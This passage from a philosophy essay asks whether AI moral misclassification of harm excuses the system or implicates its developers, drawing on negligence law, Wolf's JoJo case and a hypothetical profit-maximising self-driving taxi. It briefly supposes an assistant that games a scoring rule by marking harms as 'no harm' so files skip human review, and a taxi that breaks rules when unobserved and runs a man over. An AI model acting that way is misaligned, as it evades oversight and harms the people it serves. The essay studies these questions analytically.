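# Does an AI's Moral Misclassification of Harm Excuse the System or Implicate Its Developers?

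## The question and the concepts it needs

Moral misclassification is an error in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system gets the facts of a harm right but classifies the harm as permissible, trivial or good. The system usually took its standard of harm from data, training scores or written rules that somebody chose. This history may excuse the system, which only applied what it had learned. It may also show that the developers were careless, but each conclusion needs its own evidence.

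An invented case helps keep them apart. A public agency uses an AI assistant to review how changes in its benefit rules affect recipients. One change ends a winter fuel supplement. The assistant reviews a disabled woman's file and correctly records that the supplement paid for her heating, that she has no other money for it, and that her flat will be cold from December. In the report's last field, for effects on the claimant, it enters "no harm". The agency sends a file to a human reviewer only when that field lists a harm, so no reviewer sees hers. A reviewer could have granted her a hardship payment. In January an ambulance takes her to hospital with hypothermia.

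### Wrong about the facts, wrong about the harm

The assistant's record in this case is accurate. If it had instead misread the file and recorded that the landlord pays for the heating, "no harm" would be a factual misclassification, because the assistant would have the facts wrong and correcting the record would correct the label.

Philosophers also distinguish between factual and moral ignorance in people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* illustrates factual ignorance with a pilot who begins take-off without knowing that the gust lock, which holds a parked aircraft's controls still, is engaged. Its example of moral ignorance involves the German policemen who shot Jewish women and children at Józefów in 1942. If any of them did not know that this was wrong, they still knew what they were doing. Philosophers dispute whether moral ignorance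 ever excuses wrongdoing.

A finer distinction comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). John presses a wall button, which starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John might believe that pressing the button is wrong. Or he might believe only that it will hurt Mary, which is the feature that makes it wrong, without drawing the moral conclusion. The assistant's report resembles John's state of mind in the latter version. The cold flat is in it and the verdict is missing. (Whether software has beliefs at all is another matter. To say that a system "registered" a fact means here only that the fact shows up in its output or its workings.)

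### Excuse, justification and exemption

An excuse is a consideration that removes or reduces blame for a wrong act by an agent who can in general be blamed. It differs from a justification, which shows that the act was not wrong. Sliwa's *The Power of Excuses* illustrates the difference with two examples. In the first, a villain threatens to kill a man's child unless the man compliments the villain's hideous sweater. Lying is the right thing to do, so the man needs no excuse. In the second, the police intimidate a witness into giving false testimony that sends an innocent person to prison. If the threats against her were less serious than years in prison, she acts wrongly, but the intimidation may still excuse her.

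To justify cutting off the woman's heating, someone would have to admit that it harms her and argue that something more important requires it. In its entry, the assistant instead denied that cutting off the heating harms her.

Exemption, by contrast, applies to a being that is not the kind of agent that can be blamed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces the distinction between excuse and exemption to P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment" and the terms to Gary Watson. For Strawson, blame responds to the quality of a person's will, meaning the concern or indifference toward others that their conduct shows. Someone who hurts another person purely by accident has an excuse, because the act showed no indifference, but can still be blamed for other acts. A small child or someone with no moral sense is exempt, because nobody can reasonably demand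 better from them. Strawson thought that people rightly treat such beings as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained".

Many writers class AI systems as exempt from moral responsibility. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists four grounds: AI systems have no subjectivity, no consciousness, no concept of punishment and no ability to learn from sanctions. The last is open to argument, since low scores in training change what a model does, though perhaps not in the way a reprimand changes a person. Most philosophers agree that present computers cannot bear moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). Among the dissenters, Daniel Dennett thought that a computer able to reflect on its own beliefs and desires could be responsible. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed an intermediate status in which people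 hold artificial agents to account, by modifying or deleting them, without calling them responsible.

Asking whether an AI assistant's training excuses it assumes that the assistant is the kind of thing that can be blamed. If it is exempt from blame, it doesn't need an excuse, just as a simple tool doesn't need one when it malfunctions.

### Three routes to moral blindness

Today's general-purpose AI models first learn from enormous collections of text. Developers then train them further with reinforcement learning, a method driven by scores, and with data from particular fields, as Ramakrishnan describes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers also add written rules. At each of these stages, a system can learn that a harm does not count.

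When an assistant learns from examples, the error can arise without anyone having decided on it. Suppose the developer trained the assistant on the agency's old files, in which caseworkers had for years ticked "no harm" whenever the arithmetic of a payment was correct. Training adjusts a model until its answers match the examples, so the assistant learns to look at the arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this mechanism with a program that learns to tell huskies from wolves using pictures in which the wolves stand in snow and the huskies in towns. The program learns to detect snow, so it classifies a wolf in a town as a husky. That is a factual misclassification, and more varied pictures would probably correct it. But more files from the same caseworkers would not correct the assistant's error, because the labels themselves record the mistaken judgement.

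In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the developer gives points for closing a file without a human reviewer, then answering "no harm" earns points and reporting a harm loses them. This could be a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. But the designers may have wanted files closed this way, in which case it is not reward hacking.

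The most direct route is a rule. A specification is a set of written rules or principles about acceptable behaviour, for a model and the people who train it. Suppose it includes the rule that an effect is a harm only if it deprives the claimant of a payment to which she is entitled. The rule change has ended the woman's entitlement, so by that definition she has lost nothing. The entry "no harm" applies the definition correctly, and the moral mistake is in the definition. Developers can put such a rule in the instructions a model receives when it is in use, or give it to the people who rate the model's answers in training, where it also affects the scores.

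Real benefits offices have long run on rules of this type. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, found that automation had moved decisions on loans, benefits and fines from the officials who meet the public to the managers and computer experts who turn policy into code.

The routes also leave different traces. A written rule has an author and probably a date, and a scoring formula has an engineer who chose it. A slant in old case files may have come from several hundred tired caseworkers, with no single author, which affects what a developer could have been expected to notice.

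### Negligence, recklessness and strict liability

Negligence is failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take against a foreseeable harm. In American law the injured person must ordinarily prove four things, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out:

- *Duty.* The developer owed the claimant a duty of care.
- *Breach.* It fell short of that duty, for instance by never trying the assistant on files that describe obvious hardship.
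- *Harm.* She suffered an injury that the law recognises.
- *Causation.* The injury would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is direct enough. Foreseeability comes in here, since defendants typically answer only for injuries that they could reasonably have anticipated.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the only kind of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. But the duty of care covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. The woman's hypothermia is a bodily injury. If she had only lost the money and spent a frightened winter at her sister's, she might well have no claim, however careless the developer had been. A developer can therefore be morally at fault where negligence law offers no remedy.

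Ignorance is a weak defence to a charge of negligence if it was avoidable. Philosophers follow Holly Smith in calling an act or omission that leaves someone ignorant a "benighting act". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a variation of the treadmill case, in which John throws away the operating booklet unread, to show how blame for a later, unwitting act can derive from blame for an earlier one. A developer that skips a standard test is in much the same position as John.

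Recklessness requires more than this: the person is aware of a risk and goes ahead anyway. Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025), in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, borrow a pair of cases from the philosopher Rik Peels. A father gives his daughter a piece of chocolate that a maniac has poisoned, with no hint that anything is amiss, and he is blameless. In the other version he has heard on the news that someone is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, he sees that the bar is open, and he gives it to her all the same. He is reckless, though less to blame than if he had known about the poison. The benefits developer would be reckless in this moral sense if a tester had reported the "no harm" entries before release and the company had shipped the assistant unchanged. (Courts have their own definitions.)

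Strict liability, by contrast, applies "without regard to the defendant's level of care", as the Congressional Research Service puts it. Its best-known form covers defective products. The injured person must show that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the seller was careless. It is legally unsettled whether AI models count as products. Where strict liability does apply, an order to pay is not evidence that the developer did anything wrong.

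### Four verdicts

If the assistant is the sort of thing that can have an excuse, there are two questions, and their answers can combine in four ways.

| | Developer at fault | Developer not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| **System excused** | Training left the assistant unable to recognise the harm, and an ordinary test would have revealed this. | Training left the assistant unable to recognise the harm, and no reasonable test would have revealed this. |
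| **System not excused** | The assistant could recognise the harm and entered "no harm" anyway, after the developer had neglected its testing. | The assistant could recognise the harm and entered "no harm" anyway, although the developer had taken proper care. |

If the assistant is exempt, the rows drop out and only the question about the developer remains.

The developer is not necessarily to blame if the system is excused. An excuse for the assistant would depend on what it could recognise, given its training, while negligence depends on what the developer did, what it could have foreseen and what a careful company would have done in its place. Suppose the developer had tested the assistant on hundreds of hardship cases and it had passed them all, and the fault appeared only with a combination of circumstances that nobody had thought to test. The assistant's excuse would be as good as before,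 but the developer would have breached no duty. Perhaps the agency is to blame for its old files, or perhaps nobody is, which is the possibility that writers on the "responsibility gap" have in mind.

The law could make it easier to move from a finding of malfunction to a finding of carelessness. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model has clearly malfunctioned, courts should let a jury find carelessness without further evidence. Under the milder version of the proposal, the jury would still be free to find that there was no carelessness.

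A developer's carelessness also doesn't show that the system is excused. Suppose a human clerk does the assistant's job, and her employer has negligently given her a bad manual. She reads the file, sees that the claimant will freeze, and writes "no harm" because she wants to go home. The manual would excuse her only if it had left her unable to see the harm, and someone would have to show that it had. The assistant's other reports would be relevant evidence. If it had marked the loss of heating as serious for a dozen other claimants, then the standard was available to it, whatever the developer had neglected.

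The clerk and her employer can each be fully at fault for the same cold flat, because blame is not a fixed sum to be divided between them. Compensation is roughly a fixed sum, since the payments have to add up to the loss. The temptation to infer one verdict from the other may come partly from thinking of blame in the same way, so that blaming the developer more means blaming the machine less.

Mistakes about responsibility have practical consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in the 1990s that people use the computer as a scapegoat. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) uses the term "ethics sink" for a related problem, a responsibility gap that stays hidden because people have mistaken the system for a moral agent.

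### Blame for the past and duties for the future

All four verdicts look backward, to who was at fault for January. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to repair, prevent or correct, and it may fall on someone who is not to blame. (Philosophers also speak of "forward-looking accounts" of responsibility, which justify blame and praise by their good effects. Those are theories about blame, and a duty to repair is something else.)

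The computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn complained that his profession treated responsibility almost entirely as a matter of finding someone to blame, which gave everyone a reason to look for excuses. His example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a programmer who was asked to make an X-ray device move up and down a pole to whatever height a technician set. The program did this, but the programmer had not considered that a patient might be lying underneath, and the device crushed one. Gotterbarn held that programmers have a positive duty to consider such risks and minimize foreseeable harm, whether or not anyone would later hold them to account.

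In the benefits case, somebody has to get the woman's heating back on, search the files for others in her position and change the standard that the assistant applies. The agency may have a duty to restore the heating because it holds the money and the files, and the developer may have a duty to change the standard because nobody else can retrain the model. Neither duty requires a finding of fault. A developer that was blameless in December can still become blameworthy if it leaves the assistant unchanged after hearing about the hospital, because that is a new decision made with knowledge of the risk.

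## The dictator's son: a person whose moral outlook was formed by someone else

Philosophers who argue about whether moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing often return to JoJo, a character Susan Wolf invented in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987). JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small, undeveloped country. He gets a special education and spends his days watching his father work, and he comes to admire his father and share his values. As an adult, he sends people to prison, to their deaths or to torture chambers on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, his answer is a resounding yes.

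JoJo knows what a torture chamber is and what happens to the people in it. Because of how someone else brought him up, he doesn't know that it is wrong to send a person there on a whim. Wolf thought it "dubious at best" that he is responsible for what he does.

### Wolf's argument from sanity

Wolf used JoJo against a popular theory of responsibility, the "deep self" view, versions of which Harry Frankfurt, Charles Taylor and Gary Watson had defended. Cases like kleptomania make the theory attractive. A kleptomaniac steals because she wants to, but she may hate having the desire, and in that case the theft doesn't seem to come from her in the way that matters. According to the deep self view, people are responsible for an act if their will produces it and their deep self governs their will. The deep self consists of the values or desires that they stand behind on reflection. The philosophers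 David Faraci and David Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, set out Wolf's objection, which comes to this:

1. JoJo's will produces his cruelty, and his deep self governs his will.
2. If the deep self view were complete, JoJo would therefore be responsible.
3. JoJo is not responsible, since it is doubtful that anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently.
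4. So the deep self view leaves out a condition of responsibility.

Wolf proposed that the missing condition is sanity, in a sense she took from criminal law. Under the M'Naghten rule, an English test of legal insanity, a sane defendant knows what he is doing and knows whether it is right or wrong. Wolf's version requires the *ability* to know the difference. Requiring people to have made their own deep selves would excuse everyone, since nobody has done so. Everyone gets values from an upbringing they didn't choose, but most people's upbringing leaves them able to recognise what matters and to correct their mistakes, and JoJo's did not. Wolf drew a weaker form of the same conclusion about slaveholders, Nazis and the male chauvinists of an earlier generation, whom she considered less than fully responsible.

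This is closer to an exemption than to an excuse, because it concerns what JoJo can recognise in general rather than the circumstances of one act. The exemption is narrow, though, since nothing in the story suggests that JoJo can't see why he should keep a promise to his father.

In her 1990 book *Freedom Within Reason*, Wolf restated the condition for responsibility as the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Her example of someone who meets it is Rose, a professor who watches television when she knows she ought to be grading papers. Nothing prevents Rose from grading, so she is to blame. Paul Russell, in *Deep Responsibility and "Morality"* (2024), doubts that this distinction between Rose and JoJo can be maintained. Rose's lapse presumably also has causes she didn't control, such as a poor moral education, a troubled family or lack of sleep. If JoJo's history excuses him,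 it is hard to say why hers doesn't excuse her.

Wolf has a fair answer to this. On her view, JoJo is excused because he lacks an ability that Rose has, whatever caused her laziness. But this answer requires us to distinguish people who cannot see that something is wrong from people who merely do not see it. Faraci and Shoemaker object that JoJo's story establishes only that he does not see it. They note that he has the concepts of right and wrong, applies them confidently and gets the answers wrong. Whether he could have got them right is a separate question, which also arises about the slaveholders.

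### Tracing the ignorance back

Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman excuse people like JoJo without claiming that they lack any ability. Matthew Talbert (2013), in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, sets out their argument, though he rejects its conclusion. With a premise about belief that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes explicit, it goes:

1. People who don't know that an act is wrong are to blame for it only if they are to blame for not knowing.
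2. Nobody can decide at will what to believe, so people are to blame for not knowing only if they are to blame for some earlier act or omission that left them ignorant.
3. If they didn't know that the earlier act was wrong, they are to blame for it only if they are to blame for *that* ignorance, and so on back.
4. So blame for an ignorant act must always go back to an occasion on which the person did something wrong and knew it.

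Rosen writes that "Our first sin must be a knowing sin", but JoJo's story contains no knowing sin. His father committed the benighting acts that shaped JoJo's moral outlook in childhood.

Rosen's own examples are more domestic. In one, a man called Bill tells his wife a self-serving lie. He knows that lying to her is morally wrong, but his upbringing has convinced him, through no fault of his own, that moral considerations don't always outweigh other reasons. Rosen thinks that Bill's wife, if she understood all this, could only say "Poor Bill", because she has no more reason to resent him than if he had misread a train timetable.

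The argument excuses many people besides JoJo and Bill. Many wrongdoers believe their actions are acceptable, and an observer can rarely establish that they came to believe this through something they knowingly did. Rosen accepts that people should therefore never be confident that anyone in particular is to blame. This scepticism differs from the familiar kind that starts from determinism, as William FitzPatrick notes in the abstract of *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008), so the usual defences against determinism do not answer it.

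One way to preserve blame is to count more states of mind as knowledge. Elinor Mason's *Moral ignorance and blameworthiness* (2015) discusses Michele Moody-Adams's idea that much moral ignorance is a kind of self-deception. A chief executive who demands profits and asks not to hear where they came from already has an inkling. Moody-Adams's point preserves a good deal of ordinary blame, and probably applies to more historical slaveholders than is often assumed. It does not apply to JoJo, who is sincere and has no uncomfortable suspicion to hide from himself.

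### What he could have learned

FitzPatrick denies that the earlier fault must be a knowing one. He thinks people are also to blame for their ignorance if they could reasonably have been expected to avoid or correct it. His example is Mr. Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, supposing that Potter believes his conduct is permissible. Potter lived in an ordinary American town, where better moral views were all around him, and he was intelligent enough to consider them. He didn't, because he was arrogant, dismissive and incurious. FitzPatrick concludes that Potter is to blame for his ignorance and for what he does because of it.

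On this account, the verdict on JoJo depends on details that Wolf's story leaves open. If his country is sealed off and everyone at court flatters his father, JoJo never had Potter's opportunities, and Mason reads FitzPatrick's conditions as ruling out blame for him. If foreign visitors argued with him at dinner every week, he looks more like Potter.

Neil Levy objected that it isn't reasonable to expect even Potter to improve. Potter believes he already gives other people's opinions exactly as much attention as they deserve, so he has no reason he could recognise to give them more. Talbert agrees and compares Potter to Aristotle, whom FitzPatrick is willing to excuse for accepting slavery because his society made an easy question hard. Potter's vices also make easy questions hard for him, and if an obstacle in the culture excuses, it is unclear why an obstacle in the character shouldn't.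 FitzPatrick answers that adults have shaped their characters by their choices. Talbert replies that Potter's bad early choices must have come from early versions of the same vices.

Mason presents the difficulty as a dilemma about the phrase "should have known better". It may mean that a reasonable person would have known better, which is true of Potter but seems only to repeat that he acted badly. Or it may mean that Potter himself was at some level aware of what he ought to find out, which would make him the kind of knowing wrongdoer Rosen already allows people to blame. I think FitzPatrick's view still has some merit that his critics dismiss too quickly.

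Parents, teachers and employers hold people to standards before those people see the point of them, and being held to a standard is often how people come to see its point. If nobody could reasonably expect more of Potter than his present character supports, it would be hard to explain why anyone bothers to argue with him.

### Blame without any fault in not knowing

Elizabeth Harman and Talbert reject the first premise of the tracing argument, that morally ignorant people are to blame only if their ignorance is their own fault. They do not need JoJo to know that torture is wrong. It is enough that he is aware of the features that make it wrong, such as the pain. Talbert uses "blame" as Rosen does, for responses such as resentment, so the two are not talking past each other. His argument, applied to JoJo, is this:

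1. Resentment is appropriate when someone's conduct expresses the judgement that another person's interests do not matter.
2. JoJo knowingly has a peasant tortured on a whim and sees nothing against it, which expresses that judgement about the peasant.
3. It expresses this whether or not JoJo could have come to think otherwise.
4. So the peasant's resentment is appropriate, and JoJo is to blame.

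Talbert's example is again Potter, who hopes to send George Bailey to prison for fraud by keeping $8,000 that George's uncle mislaid. George can justify his resentment by pointing to what Potter did and why. It would be odd to ask him to give it up on the ground that Potter saw no reason to care about him, since that is what George resents.

Factual ignorance usually reveals less about a person's attitudes than moral ignorance does. A parent who forgets that a child is in the back of a hot car may love the child as much as any parent does, and the forgetting may express no judgement about the child. But people who know what they are doing to someone and think it is fine have usually revealed what they think of that person.

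Levy objects that blaming JoJo is unfair. JoJo could not have reached the right answer by reasoning from anything he believed or wanted, so he had no fair chance to avoid doing wrong. Talbert replies that a compulsion excuses because it bypasses a person's judgement, so the act is little evidence of what he values, whereas JoJo's judgement is in full control of what he does. This explains why JoJo's acts are his own, but Levy could accept that and still think it unfair to direct anger at someone for an outlook he had no way to escape. The two disagree about whether blame requires a fair opportunity to avoid it, and Talbert's argument largely assumes that it doesn't.

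Harman, whose position Mason describes, also holds that people who know the non-moral facts usually have enough evidence that they are doing wrong. That would matter in JoJo's case, because he can hear the screams. But Harman thinks someone could be to blame even for a false moral belief that the evidence supported, because they could still have believed the truth and were obliged to. Mason agrees that blame doesn't require a mistake in handling evidence, but rejects Harman's argument for this. Mason holds that failing in an obligation isn't enough to make someone blameworthy, and that blame also depends on something about the person's will.

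### Mason's two kinds of blame

Mason complains that views like Talbert's treat JoJo no differently from someone who had every advantage and became a torturer anyway. These views rely on attributability, the sense of responsibility in which an act reveals something bad about the agent, whether or not the agent deserves punishment. JoJo's acts reveal as much cruelty as his father's, yet many people feel that his childhood should make some difference to how we judge him.

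Mason separates three things that the case combines: JoJo's capacity to grasp morality, his bad will and the circumstances that formed him. She also distinguishes two kinds of blame. Ordinary blame is for people who know at some level that they are doing wrong. Those who blame them in this way treat them as members of a shared moral community and implicitly demand that they make amends. "Objective" blame is for people who don't grasp that they are doing wrong but whose attitudes are still bad. Those who blame them in this way disapprove of them, despise them or disown them, without expecting an apology.

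Mason illustrates the second kind with a character of Rosen's, a husband called Kleinbart who upsets his wife by telling an indiscreet story at a dinner party. He fails to notice her distress because he doesn't care about her very much, although he conscientiously tries to make up for this. Rosen thinks it unfair to blame him. Mason thinks his wife can blame him objectively, simply for being a husband who doesn't love her. Mason then extends the story so that a slow poison turns out to have destroyed Kleinbart's love. This weakens even the objective blame, and his wife may feel something closer to pity.

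JoJo's upbringing works like the poison. Mason imagines that his father, Jo the First, grew up in a fairly liberal society and took power in a bloody coup. Even if Jo sincerely sees nothing wrong in what he does, objective blame applies to him in full. It applies to JoJo too, but it fades as people consider what his father did to him and begin to see him less as an agent and more as a product. Mason regards this as a further step away from dealing with JoJo as a person, not as letting him off, and she thinks an international criminal court should hold him accountable just as it would his father.

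Mason and Wolf both sympathize with JoJo, but Wolf excuses him because he lacks the capacity to tell right from wrong, while Mason calls that capacity "surprisingly irrelevant". She argues that a person with a normal childhood might lack it too and would still be fully open to objective blame. JoJo both lacks the capacity and had a terrible childhood, so intuitions about him can't show which of the two excuses him.

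Mason's account also has an awkward consequence. She accepts that if scientists found a genetic mutation behind the cruelty of someone like Jo, objective blame of him would weaken too, and that it keeps its full force only while his badness remains unexplained. So a scientific discovery could make Jo less blameworthy even though he hadn't changed. Mason could reply that the discovery would reveal damage that was already there. But she would then need an account of which causes count as damage, and she leaves the full defence of one for another occasion.

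### What people think of JoJo

Wolf presented her verdict on JoJo as what people naturally think before they have a theory. Faraci and Shoemaker had noticed that their students needed a lot of coaching to agree with it, so they ran an experiment to test whether people do think this. Ninety students at Bowling Green State University each read one of three stories, thirty per story, and rated how blameworthy JoJo was from 1 (not at all) through 4 (somewhat) to 7 (completely).

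The control story described a sadistic dictator without mentioning his childhood. He received an average blame rating of 5.8, and half of the students gave him a 7. Another group read a version close to Wolf's, which added that the country was completely isolated and left out her remark that JoJo's way of life expressed a "crazy" sort of power. This JoJo averaged 4.77, and everyone assigned him some blame. In the remaining story, JoJo spends a year in a developed country when he is 21, sees that leaders there treat their subjects with respect, and goes home to torture people as before. He averaged 4.93.

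The drop from 5.8 to 4.77 was statistically significant, so the students thought JoJo's upbringing mattered. But they still considered him more than somewhat to blame, which is very different from Wolf's verdict. Faraci and Shoemaker had expected the year abroad to restore much of the blame, but the ratings of the two JoJos did not differ significantly. They admit that this result leaves room for Wolf's view, since students may have assumed that JoJo was incapable of learning from the better way of life he saw. Their own explanation is that a year's exposure wouldn't dislodge ignorance this deep, and that people blame JoJo less because it would be *difficult*, though still possible, for him to see the truth.

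The results don't show which of these explanations is right. Groups of thirty are too small to show that the year abroad made no difference, as Faraci and Shoemaker partly concede. More importantly for Wolf, none of the stories describes JoJo as unable to tell right from wrong. A student who gave him a 5 may have thought that people with this inability deserve no blame, but doubted that JoJo was one of them. The experiment counts against Wolf's claim about what people find obvious, but much less against her view that such people aren't responsible.

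*Huck vs. JoJo* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2014), a larger follow-up, fits the difficulty explanation better. Participants read about Tom, a white racist who spits on a black man who has fallen in the street. When Tom had been raised to respect everyone and became a racist as an adult, 84 people gave him an average blame rating of 6.68. When he had learned his racism as a child on an isolated island, another 84 gave him 5.4. Other participants read that Tom went against his beliefs and helped the man up, and they gave the islander *more* credit, 5.40 against 4.28. Both results make sense if people thought that the island made decency harder for him, but it would be strange to praise him more if they thought it had left him unable to respond to moral reasons. However, the Tom from the better home had also rejected what he learned there, and some of the extra blame may be for that.

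In a post for Oxford University Press (2015), Shoemaker reports that studies have repeatedly found that people think moral ignorance reduces JoJo's blame, but only a little. In *Does Non-Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi varied whether people knew the circumstances of their actions and found that ignorance of the facts also affects ordinary judgements.

### Does the father's blame grow as the son's shrinks?

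Most of this literature says little about Jo the First. If JoJo is less to blame for a peasant's torture, it is natural to feel that his father must be more to blame, as if each crime carried a fixed amount of blame to be divided among people. The students' ratings can't test this, because no student judged both father and son for the same crime.

The philosophers' accounts can at least be applied to both men. Suppose that Jo knew torture was wrong. Suppose instead that Jo's father had raised him as Jo later raised JoJo, and that neither man ever had a real chance to learn better.

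| Account | JoJo | Jo, if he knew better | Jo, if he had JoJo's childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Not responsible | Responsible | Not responsible |
| Rosen and Zimmerman | Not to blame | To blame | Not to blame |
| FitzPatrick | Not to blame | To blame | Not to blame |
| Talbert | To blame | To blame | To blame |
| Mason | Weakened objective blame | Ordinary blame | Weakened objective blame |

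On Talbert's account, both Jo and JoJo are to blame in every version of the case. On Wolf's, if Jo had JoJo's childhood, neither is responsible, and the blame does not pass to anyone else. On any of these accounts, we can judge each man without first judging the other.

The objection that these philosophers should have divided a fixed sum of blame between Jo and JoJo implies something very hard to believe. Suppose a historian finds letters from JoJo's grandfather proving that Jo's childhood was as bad as his son's. Jo now has whatever excuse JoJo has. If the sum were fixed, the letters would make JoJo guiltier, although his childhood, his beliefs and his orders have not changed.

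The total blame can also grow, because being fully to blame means having no excuse, and two people can both lack an excuse. A poisoner who tricks a nurse into giving a fatal injection is a murderer, and the nurse, who thought it was medicine, is innocent. If the nurse knows what is in the syringe and gives the injection anyway, both are murderers, and the poisoner is no less guilty. Similarly, JoJo might come back from his year abroad convinced that torture is wrong and carry on because he enjoys it. He would then be fully to blame, and his father, who trained him to do it, would have no better excuse than before.

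Zimmerman criticised the fixed-sum picture in the 1980s and denied that one person's involvement ever reduces another's responsibility. That may be too strong. Suppose a prisoner dies only if two officials both sign the order. Some philosophers would say each official is less responsible for the death than someone whose signature alone was enough, because each contributed only part of the cause. Even then, no responsibility passes from one official to the other. If a faulty machine had supplied the second signature, the first official's contribution would have been just as partial, but none of his blame would have passed to the machine.

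The idea that Jo and JoJo share a fixed sum of blame probably seems so plausible because the same facts often affect both men. If Jo banned foreign books so that his son would never read a word against torture, the ban increases Jo's blame because it makes his conduct worse, and reduces JoJo's because it makes the son's ignorance harder to escape. If JoJo finds the books anyway, understands them and ignores them, his blame goes up, but Jo's ban is no less wicked.

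The duty to stop the torture does not depend on who was to blame for imprisoning the victims. Once Jo is dead, only JoJo can release them, but he is the person in the country least likely to see that he should.

An AI system whose training taught it to disregard a harm resembles JoJo in that other people chose the examples it learned from and it did nothing to cause its own ignorance. But it had no childhood, so its training did not damage a child who might have grown up differently. Its later chances to learn also depend mostly on other people. JoJo can go abroad and come home changed, whereas a deployed model may take in an objection during a conversation and keep nothing of it unless its developers store it or retrain the model. The system also has no private life in which it might befriend the people it harms. In one respect, though, its excuse is weaker than JoJo's, because a general-purpose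 language model has usually learned from a vast range of human writing, including far more arguments against cruelty than JoJo could have heard at his father's court.

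## The profit-maximising taxi: can indifference built in by design belong to the machine?

Travis drives a taxi and cares only about profit. He has learned that he earns most by driving fast, and that obeying traffic rules usually helps, except when nobody is watching. One night, in a long, narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. There is no way around him, and stopping or turning back would take a lot of time. It is dark and the passengers are deep in conversation, so Travis runs the man over.

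Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, pair this story with one about Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal. Tesber has also learned that breaking the rules is more efficient when nobody is watching. It detects the man, the dark and the distracted passengers, calculates that driving on will maximise profit, and drives on. The philosophers argue that if Travis is to blame for driving on, so is Tesber.

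Tesber counts the man only as a possible delay, and treats the harm to him as trivial by giving it no weight. It hasn't mistaken him for a plastic bag, so a better camera would not have saved him. It also doesn't label his death "no harm", as the benefits assistant did with the cold flat.

### What it means to blame a taxi

Altehenger and colleagues consider only attributability, or what an act reveals about the agent. In their example, two people step on your foot. Abegail does it because someone pushed her, and Babila does it because she wants to hurt you. Your foot hurts just as much either way, but only Babila's act shows that she is cruel. Blaming her in this sense means judging her cruel and disapproving of what she did. It doesn't require anger or resentment, or imply that she deserves punishment or has to justify herself to anyone.

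Talbert and some others think that attributability is the only kind of responsibility. Altehenger and colleagues assume that it is one kind among several, since otherwise a taxi that was blameworthy in this sense would be blameworthy in every sense. They accept that, as a result, blaming Tesber doesn't help people who worry about responsibility gaps and want to know whom to punish or who owes the victim's family an explanation.

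### From indifference to a missing desire

The argument uses a theory from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's book *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On this theory, to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, or for its own sake. An agent is to blame for an act if an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad explains it, or if the *lack* of an intrinsic desire for something right or good does.

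The right or good can be "complete" or "partial". If utilitarianism were true, a desire for the complete right would be a desire to maximise happiness. A desire for the partial right is a desire to do something there is some moral reason to do, such as relieving suffering, telling the truth or not killing people. The desire also has to be for the right thing under the right description, so a driver who avoids pedestrians only because hitting them would dent the car doesn't have a desire to avoid killing.

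Applied to Tesber, the argument is this:

1. An agent is to blame for an act if the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good explains it.
2. Tesber is capable of having intrinsic desires.
3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, because its only intrinsic desire on the road is to maximise profit.
4. The lack of this desire explains why Tesber ran the man over.
5. So Tesber is to blame for running him over.

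Altehenger and colleagues presuppose the first premise and admit that it is controversial. Rival theories hold that caring about something involves emotions, or judgements about what matters. Altehenger and colleagues set these theories aside because they don't want to claim that AI systems have emotions or make such judgements. An opponent who blames Travis because he *judges* that the man's life doesn't matter, much as Talbert blames JoJo, can therefore simply say that Tesber makes no such judgement and isn't to blame.

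### Can a taxi want anything?

The third premise is stipulated in the story, but the second needs defending. Altehenger and colleagues go through four theories of desire.

According to the standard functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make money, and this tendency doesn't depend on any deeper one. A critic might say that Tesber's representations are not real beliefs because, for instance, they play no part in speech. But that standard would also deny beliefs and desires to infants, most animals and people with severe aphasia.

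A "teleofunctionalist" identifies a desire with a state whose function is to cause certain behaviour. In animals that function comes from evolution or learning, and in Tesber it could come from learning or from the designers' intentions. Someone who denied that design can give a state its function would have to say that an android that processed information exactly as a human does had no desires.

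Arpaly and Schroeder favour the reward theory. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. The smile triggers a learning signal in his brain that strengthens the connection between seeing her step and making his, so he is more likely to respond the same way next time. On the reward theory, Louis's desire for people to smile at him consists in his learning system being set up so that representing a smile makes a positive signal more likely. Reinforcement learning in machines has the same structure. So on this theory, if representing a profit triggers the signal that strengthens whatever Tesber has just done, Tesber intrinsically desires profit.

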